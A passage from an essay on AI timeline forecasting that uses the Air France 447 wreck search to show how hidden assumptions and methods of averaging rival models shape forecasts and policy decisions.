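The last mistake is to hide a decisive parameter. Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, wrote that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions at the start, and that readers of less ideal papers have to search for them. Davidson's report is long, but its summary identifies the first-trial probability as the most important input, and he published a tool that lets readers change it. A single value where there should be a range is the warning sign, as with the rate of algorithmic progress in Biological Anchors.

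The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how much can depend on one such assumption. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009. After two years of failed searches, French investigators asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to combine everything known about the crash and the earlier searches into a map of probabilities. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes their work. Searchers who used the map found the wreck within a week. Welsh's *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that an early search, which listened for the aircraft's beacons, seems to have passed over the crash site. According to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), that search would very probably have found the beacons if they had been working properly.

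As a hypothetical example, suppose an area has a 40% chance of containing the wreck, and a search that would detect working beacons there 90% of the time detects nothing. If the beacons certainly worked, the chance that the wreck is there falls to 6%. If there is a 30% chance that they had failed, it falls only to 20%. Anyone who treated working beacons as a fact would probably have looked elsewhere. Welsh also asked whether the analysts had carried the uncertainty in their scenario weights through to the conclusion. A forecaster should ask the same about every weight in the tables above.

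### A number that nobody believes

Some people object to combining the cases because the concepts contradict one another. In the example, the combined chance of a sharp acceleration is 25.5%, but people who hold the three views put it at 60%, 5% and 50%. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes statisticians' version of this objection, which is that there is a tension in giving prior probabilities to models everyone knows to be false. It also quotes a reply that averaging lets forecasters approximate possibilities outside the list of models better than any single model would.

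The objection is right about some ways of combining. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that David Roodman's main criticism of Biological Anchors concerned its "ecumenical" approach to its different anchors. It also describes how Bayesians combine two bell-shaped estimates of the same quantity, by averaging their centres and giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose one concept implies that training an AI takes 10³⁰ operations and another implies 10³⁴, each give or take a factor of ten. The combined estimate is 10³², give or take a factor of about five. This method is sensible for two noisy measurements of the same quantity, but it is a bad mistake for rival causal stories, because its best guess, 10³², is unlikely under both.

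An average of probabilities doesn't have this fault. The analysts of the Air France crash kept two possible crash sites on the map and gave each a probability, rather than sending searchers to a point halfway between them. In the same way, 25.5% is the betting odds of someone who doesn't know which of the three stories is right, rather than a description of a moderate acceleration that lies between them.

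People who have to act need odds of this kind, even if they never write them down. Suppose a $10 billion precaution would prevent $100 billion of damage if there were a sharp acceleration. On those figures alone, a government should take the precaution if the chance of a sharp acceleration is above 10%. Every set of starting weights in the sensitivity analysis puts the chance above 10%, so the government can decide without settling the argument about concepts. If the precaution cost $30 billion, the chance would have to be above 30%, and the decision would depend on the weights.

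A single number can also hide information that matters when choosing precautions. If growth modes are the right concept, the gains should spread across many firms, and watching one company closely would achieve little. If the research loop is the right concept, a few companies could pull ahead before the rest of the economy changes much, and watching them would be among the most useful things a government could do. A forecaster should therefore publish each concept's forecast and weight next to the combined figure.
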